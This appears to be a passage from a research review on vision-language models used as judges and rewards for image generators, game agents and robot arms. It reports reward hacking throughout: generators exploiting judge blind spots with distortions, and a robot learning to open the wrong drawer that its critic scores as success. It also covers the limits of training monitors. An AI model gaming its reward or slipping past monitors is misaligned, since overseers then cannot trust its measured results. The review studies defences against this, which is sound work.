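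A ranking of models can be correct even when many of the labels behind it are wrong, but a CBM learns from every wrong label. If an annotator regularly calls azure floors blue, a CBM trained on its labels will learn to do the same. That mistake wouldn't change a ranking of six models if it affected them all equally. So neither GPT-4o's success at ranking nor LLaVA-Phi3's failure shows whether their labels are good enough to train on.

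Nobody appears to have used GPT-4o or a newer VLM to repeat Debole and colleagues' comparison. They avoided larger models because of the computing cost, but that is a weaker reason now. Labelling 39 concepts in each of the 25,000 face images used for training would take 975,000 answers and cost about $100 at the price Lu and Zhong paid to run LLaVA-NeXT.

The closest experiment is in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which extracts concepts from the internal representations of an ordinary classifier. A multimodal language model then names each concept and labels it on a subset of the images. When each decision was limited to a similar number of concepts, the resulting CBMs predicted their concepts better than earlier designs did. However, the classifier had already learned these concepts, so they should be easier to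 predict than concepts that people chose in advance.

Researchers have also used current VLMs to judge CBMs. In *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026), five small open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, rated the explanations of three CBMs from 1 to 9. In comparisons where people preferred one explanation, the sum of the five ratings agreed with them 70.7% of the time, compared with 45.5% to 63.3% for individual judges and 50% expected from random rankings. Part of the sum's advantage probably comes from breaking ties, because the test counted equal ratings as wrong and five judges seldom produce equal sums.

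These judges received the image, the true class, the predicted class and up to five of the concepts that contributed most to the prediction. They could reject an explanation that mentioned a necktie if nobody in the image wore one. But if a woman in a photograph had rosy cheeks, they couldn't tell whether the score for "rosy cheeks" reflected her cheeks or her gender.

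## Training on the scores: image generators and simulated agents

The labels for concept bottleneck models were complete before training began, so the models could copy the annotators' mistakes but not cause more of them. A generator or agent that learns from a judge's scores of its own outputs can cause more mistakes by moving towards outputs that the judge gets wrong. Researchers have trained many systems this way and often report gains, though the evidence usually comes from another model.

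### An image generator that learns from criticism

Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *UniEvo-VL*, trained the open image generator Qwen-Image-2512 on written criticism instead of a numerical reward. The generator draws an image for a prompt, and a VLM lists the image's faults and revises the prompt to correct them. For example, if the prompt asked for two red cups and the image shows three, the revised prompt stresses exactly two. A slowly updated copy of the generator then works from the revised prompt while the generator works from the original. Generators of this type start from noise and remove it in steps, and at each selected step training pulls the generator's prediction towards the copy's. A stricter version also draws a new image from the revised prompt and discards the example if the VLM rejects that image.

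| Critic | GenEval | GenEval 2 | Text in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.747 | 32.58 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.808 | 32.37 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-VL, stricter version | 0.818 | 35.07 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.882 | 35.53 | 0.775 |

The first row averages several runs. In the run with GPT-5.6 Luna, an outside model, GenEval 2 rose from 32.97 to 35.53. Using Qwen3-VL as the critic is closer to self-criticism, because the generator processes its prompts with an older model from the same family. Without the stricter check, Qwen3-VL's criticism improved GenEval but slightly lowered the other two scores.

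No people judged these images. GenEval relies on the object detector and CLIP, which have drifted away from human judgement. The GenEval 2 scores come from Qwen3-VL-8B, which has the same family and size as the Qwen critic and may make the same mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash provides a better check because it took no part in training. It checked the images detail by detail, and on GenEval the share it passed rose from 95.3% to 96.9% with the Qwen critic and 98.8% with Luna. On GenEval 2 the share rose from 81.7% to 82.2% with the Qwen critic and 83.2% with Luna. The Qwen critic helped most with object positions, according to both Gemini and the detector. The gains are therefore probably real, but they are small on GenEval 2, the harder benchmark.

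A newer generator, Qwen-Image-2.1, gained far more, with its GenEval 2 score rising from 13.3 to 40.4, averaged over three runs. But most of that gain came from better prompts alone. In a control run, a language model rewrote each prompt without seeing an image, and the generator learned from the rewritten prompts in the same way. The control run scored 32.4, which is almost three quarters of the improvement in the matching run with criticism, which scored 39.4.

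Training also lowered scores by 1 to 4 points out of 100 on prompts that Qwen-Image-2512 had already handled well. Some images drifted towards muted colours and plain, light backgrounds, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the way their feedback prompts ask for realism. The automated ratings of visual quality still rose, so the drift did not show up in them.

Other researchers have the generator judge itself. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) used BAGEL, a model that draws images and answers questions about them. In their system, UniCorn, BAGEL writes 5,000 prompts, draws eight images for each, rates them from 0 to 10 and trains on the best, along with captions, verdicts and corrections derived from the same images. This training raised BAGEL's scores by 4.0 points on GenEval and 5.0 on WISE, a benchmark of images that require world knowledge. *Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026) reports a 3% gain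 on GenEval for each of three models trained on unlabelled images with rewards for self-consistency.

Mathematics problems offer a cleaner test because their correct answers let researchers measure the gain without a judge. In *When Models Judge Themselves*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual problems without using the answers, with a frozen copy of the model as judge. Average accuracy on two tests was 22.7% before training. Rewarding answers by the judge's score alone added 1.6 points, and rewarding them only by how often the model repeated them added 0.2. Combining the two, with the judge's score adjusting the repetition reward within fixed limits, added 4.3. They warn that raw judge scores make training unstable, because a few high-scoring answers can dominate the updates.

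### Four rewards and the same distortions

Hong and colleagues looked for damage as well as gains. They trained Janus-Pro, another model that both draws and answers questions, with four different rewards:

- HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences
- Grounding DINO, the text-guided detector, which checks for the requested objects
- a fine-tuned VLM that judges whether an image matches its prompt
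- HPS and Grounding DINO together

They tracked eight scores during training. Each single reward raised its own score but mostly did not improve the others. Training on HPS also raised the aesthetic score, but the images matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. With the detector or the VLM judge, the reward rose steadily while scores for human preference and image quality fell. Combining rewards gave steadier but smaller gains. Three broader scores, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any reward.

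The images changed in ways that fit the rewards. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours, while training on the detector or the VLM judge produced simple scenes built around the requested objects. All four rewards also led to bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and blends of different things, such as a human body with a bear's head.

The detector and the VLM judge often gave the clean and distorted images in the 202 pairs the same score, which helps explain why no reward prevented this. The table shows how often each score ranked the clean image higher, and its accuracy figures count a tie as half a point.

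| Score | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned VLM judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

Scorers with accuracy near 50% can have different problems. When the VLM judge did choose, it was right in 39 of 53 pairs, so it doesn't favour distorted images. But its ties provide no training signal against a distortion that accompanies some other change. The aesthetic score and MANIQA, which is meant to measure image quality, ranked the distorted image higher more often than chance would explain, so training on either could make distortions more common.

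### A judge that looks for distortions

Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, adds their artifact judge as an extra reward. The judge is Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its prompt began as a plain question about unrealistic artifacts. A program then had a language model rewrite the question in response to the judge's mistakes on about 200 labelled images. The final prompt covers odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

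ArtifactReward ranked the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, an accuracy of 80%. If those pairs include images used to improve the prompt, the figure is too high.

The next table gives WISE results for the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. GPT-4o rated the images. Each arrow goes from the score without ArtifactReward to the score with it.

| Reward in training | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
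|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 |
| VLM judge | 0.321 → 0.334 | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 |

Realism rose in every setting. Aesthetics fell in the two settings that included HPS, and Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less saturated colour. If GPT-4o is biased towards strong colours, as HPS is, the drop in aesthetics is hardly a loss.

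Training on each of the four original rewards also improved on the untrained model in every column, including realism, which is surprising because these rewards produced the distortions that the study set out to explain. Perhaps the images improved overall despite the distortions, or GPT-4o's ratings, like the other scores, may have failed to reflect them. The damage is clearer in the version with seven billion parameters, where HPS lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416 while raising aesthetics from 0.553 to 0.653. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.661. The study's second benchmark also uses models as raters, so it doesn't show how people would rank the images.

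### Agents paid for unfinished tasks

An agent acts over many steps, and a reward given too early can stop its progress. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied this in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and Minigrid, where an agent must visit objects in a given order. The agents followed written walkthroughs. After each step, a contrastive model compared recent frames with the current instruction, and the agent received a reward based on their similarity.

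The similarity between a clip's embedding and an instruction's is a poor sign that the agent has completed the task. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, a clip of someone picking up the tool already matches half of it. The embeddings also carry little information about order, so doing maintenance before switching off the machinery produces a similar embedding to doing it afterwards. Huang and colleagues cut clips short, swapped the order of events and negated instructions, and the similarity stayed high. During training in Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards across large parts of the map, even for falling off cliffs.

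The resulting agents did worse than an agent with no extra reward. Averaged over the three games, two versions of the similarity reward scored 41% and 49% lower than DEIR, a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations that uses no language. DEIR is a strong comparison, and an agent with only the game's own rewards also scored 28% below it. But the two VLM versions still scored about 20% and 33% lower than that agent, calculated from the published scores.

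To compare missed rewards with false ones, Huang and colleagues replaced the VLM with a perfect judge and added mistakes on purpose. In one version, some completed steps went unrewarded. In the other, the agent got a small one-off reward of 0.1 at a share of the map's locations. The false rewards did more harm, but how much more must depend on how much of each error was added, because a map has many more locations than steps worth rewarding. The researchers also acknowledge that the games give rewards very rarely, which may exaggerate the harm. In other tasks, a reward for partial progress could help.

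Their remedy, BiMI, pays only for confident matches. If $s$ is the similarity, $\hat{q}$ a threshold and $p$ the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the instruction appeared complete, the reward is

$$r = \max\left(\mathbf{1}[s \ge \hat{q}] - p,\; 0\right)$$

The threshold is set so that a chosen share of the clips that do complete their instructions pass. The agent can collect the reward only once per instruction. Subtracting $p$ lowers the reward for instructions that often seem complete. An instruction that appeared complete in 30% of steps earns a reward of 0.7 instead of 1.

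BiMI undid much of the damage from the VLM rewards, raising the average scores of the two similarity rewards by 67% and 22%. Most of the gain came from Minigrid, and both scores fell in Crafter. DEIR alone still did better in all three games. BiMI combined with DEIR beat DEIR alone by more than 50% in Montezuma's Revenge and roughly matched it in Minigrid, but scored at least a third lower in Crafter.

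Later work still favours simple verdicts over fine-grained scores. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) argues that VLMs are better at detecting success than at estimating exact rewards. Its method asks the VLM to judge only selected images from promising attempts, and it outperformed other VLM-based methods on 12 simulated robot tasks.

### Robots that improve and get worse together

A model that judges whether a robot succeeded can still mistake one task for another. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether a robot has carried out an instruction. Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and pulled out the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points.

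| Reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True result from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because most failures were attempts in which little happened, and those are easy to recognise. The success rate also looked good, so it would not have revealed this weakness on its own.

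The same thing happened on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, Robometer training raised correct openings from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Training on the simulator's true result gave 20.0% correct openings and 10.0% wrong-drawer failures. A yes-or-no test does not fix the problem either. In one set of attempts, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures passed Robometer's own threshold for success, compared with only 73% of the successes.

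Luo and colleagues explain the pattern with the formula for training under a penalty for moving away from the starting model. By this formula, an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. On the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer mostly replaces attempts that achieve nothing, so it becomes more common even if it scores no higher than opening the right one. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube but chose between two cubes by position, so stacking the wrong cube replaced stacking the right one and could become more common only by scoring higher. Using the scores of the untrained arm's attempts, the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements of the cubes. In that arrangement they rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two they did not increase. The rule's predictions were correct in all nine studies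 where the researchers applied it.

For the video model that learned to warm the light, the check would also have flagged the warmly lit failures before training, because they scored 0.99 when the average edit scored 0.35. But the check requires sorting the failures by kind first. The simulator did this for the robot, while people would have to do it for the video model by looking at a sample of its edits.

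Luo and colleagues also fixed the reward. They re-rendered each attempt with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting position, then scored the new frames. An opened upper drawer appears closed in these frames, so opening it earns no reward. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. On the real arm, the two rates were 18.3% and 10.8%. The corrected reward works as well as training on the true result and needs no labels, but it requires a way to redraw the scene with chosen objects moved. For edited face videos, that would be a hard problem in itself, since lighting and hair aren't separate objects.

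### Combined rewards and vetoes

The most common safeguard is to add several rewards together, in the hope that a trick that inflates one will lower another. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, this only reduced the problem. Ba and colleagues provide evidence from ten human raters and 300 prompts. They attribute much of the problem to fixed targets, because some prompts allow much higher scores than others. Their method draws 50 images for each prompt, finds those that no other image beats on all the scores, and trains the generator towards them.

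The raters preferred the resulting images to those of the untrained generator 76% of the time, and to those of a generator trained on a weighted sum of four rewards 80% of the time. This suggests that training on the weighted sum did not improve the images much. The preference rate was only 61% against a generator trained on just the most accurate of the four rewards. Adding weaker judges to a good one may therefore make the reward worse.

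Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) combined rewards more carefully in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They started from a reward model trained on about five million human votes from Arena, a site where people compare images from two anonymous generators. When they trained on this reward alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined.

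A VLM also answers two checklists for each image. The first covers whether everything in the prompt is present. The second covers things that shouldn't be there, and applies only when the prompt calls for a literal reading. An elephant the prompt didn't mention would lower the score of a product photograph, but not of a loosely described fantasy scene.

The VLM also looks for known tricks, such as garbled text that nobody requested, or photographic realism in what should be a cartoon. For the latter, it compares the image with one from the untrained generator, in both orders to cancel position bias. If $z$ is an image's preference reward relative to the rest of the batch, and $v$ is 1 when the VLM finds a trick and 0 otherwise, training uses

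$$\bar{z} = z - v\max(z, 0)$$

An image with a preference reward of 1.5 gets 0 if it contains a known trick, while an image with a preference reward of −0.5 stays at −0.5 whether or not it contains one. The detector never adds to the preference reward, so the generator can't score above that reward by avoiding known tricks. It can still raise its reward by using tricks that nobody has listed.

In blind votes on Arena, the open generator FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points over its untrained version, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram-4, which started out stronger, gained about 20 points, or 53%. These are human judgements of new images, but Arena's own researchers ran the study, and the reward was trained on votes from the same site. The leaderboard compares generators trained with the full method to the untrained ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the vetoes.

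### Penalties, comparisons and a reward that keeps learning

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several safeguards on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. The main reward was PickScore, another version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences. Separate runs rewarded legible text.

| Training | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.70 | 0.58 |
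| Flow-GRPO | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| Flow-GRPO with a penalty for leaving the starting model | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| Both rewards combined | 21.60 | 0.91 |
| Adv-GRPO, Mao and colleagues' own method | 22.78 | 0.91 |

The penalty removed about seven eighths of the gain in PickScore and a third of the gain in text accuracy. A smaller penalty would have preserved more of these gains, but Mao and colleagues report that it fails to prevent reward hacking. They were promoting a rival method and may not have looked hard for the best setting. The robot study points to a more basic limit, which is that distance from the starting point doesn't by itself distinguish good changes from bad ones. Arms trained on Robometer ended up about as far from their starting point as arms trained on rewards that didn't encourage the wrong drawer.

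Adv-GRPO changes the PickScore reward during training. For each prompt, it uses eight reference images from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. Whenever the generator's images score higher on average than these references, Adv-GRPO treats this as a sign of reward hacking and retrains the last layers of PickScore to rate the references higher. The generator then trains against the corrected reward. The text reward follows fixed rules and can't be retrained this way, so in the run that uses it, Adv-GRPO combines it with the CLIP similarity between each image and a reference image.

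Twelve people preferred the quality of images from the generator trained with the retrained PickScore over those from ordinary Flow-GRPO in 70.0% of comparisons, although the original PickScore rated the two almost equally. The retraining didn't remove all of PickScore's bias, and image quality was still somewhat lower than the untrained generator's. Replacing PickScore with a classifier built on DINOv2, an image encoder that uses no text, worked better. It improved aesthetics, quality and agreement with the prompt over the untrained generator, and won 72.4% of the comparisons on aesthetics.

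This method needs good reference images, and it trains the reward to recognize what they look like. That should help prevent distorted rackets, but it may do little to prevent a warmly lit clip of a brown-haired speaker, which can look just as real as the clip the user asked for.

Retraining can also weaken the visual reasoning that made a VLM attractive as a judge. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on human preferences has this effect.

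There is much less evidence for pairwise rewards. *WeLM-Image* (2026) trains a VLM to compare two images for the same prompt, then trains a second model on many such comparisons to score single images, so each new image needs only one call. The pairwise reward is one of four VLM rewards in that system, so the results don't isolate its effect. Nobody appears to have tested whether comparisons resist reward hacking better than single scores. A judge with a bias towards warm light will presumably show the same bias in comparisons.

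### Checks from outside the reward

A VLM judge can monitor training for problems without contributing to the reward. Ba and colleagues showed a VLM examples of early collapse for each reward and had it periodically check new images for the same signs. When it found them, the program dropped the responsible reward and restored an earlier version of the generator. On 200 expert-assessed images, GPT-4o agreed with the experts 90.5% of the time, Qwen3-VL-32B 87.5% and GLM-4.5V 84.0%. Each check cost $0.015, and the total was 0.4% of the cost of training.

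That is practical to do routinely, but the inspector looks for kinds of collapse that people have already seen. A clean picture of a robot opening the wrong drawer shows no sign of these. Luo and colleagues found that error because the simulator recorded which drawer had moved, information that neither Robometer nor the robot's success rate provided.
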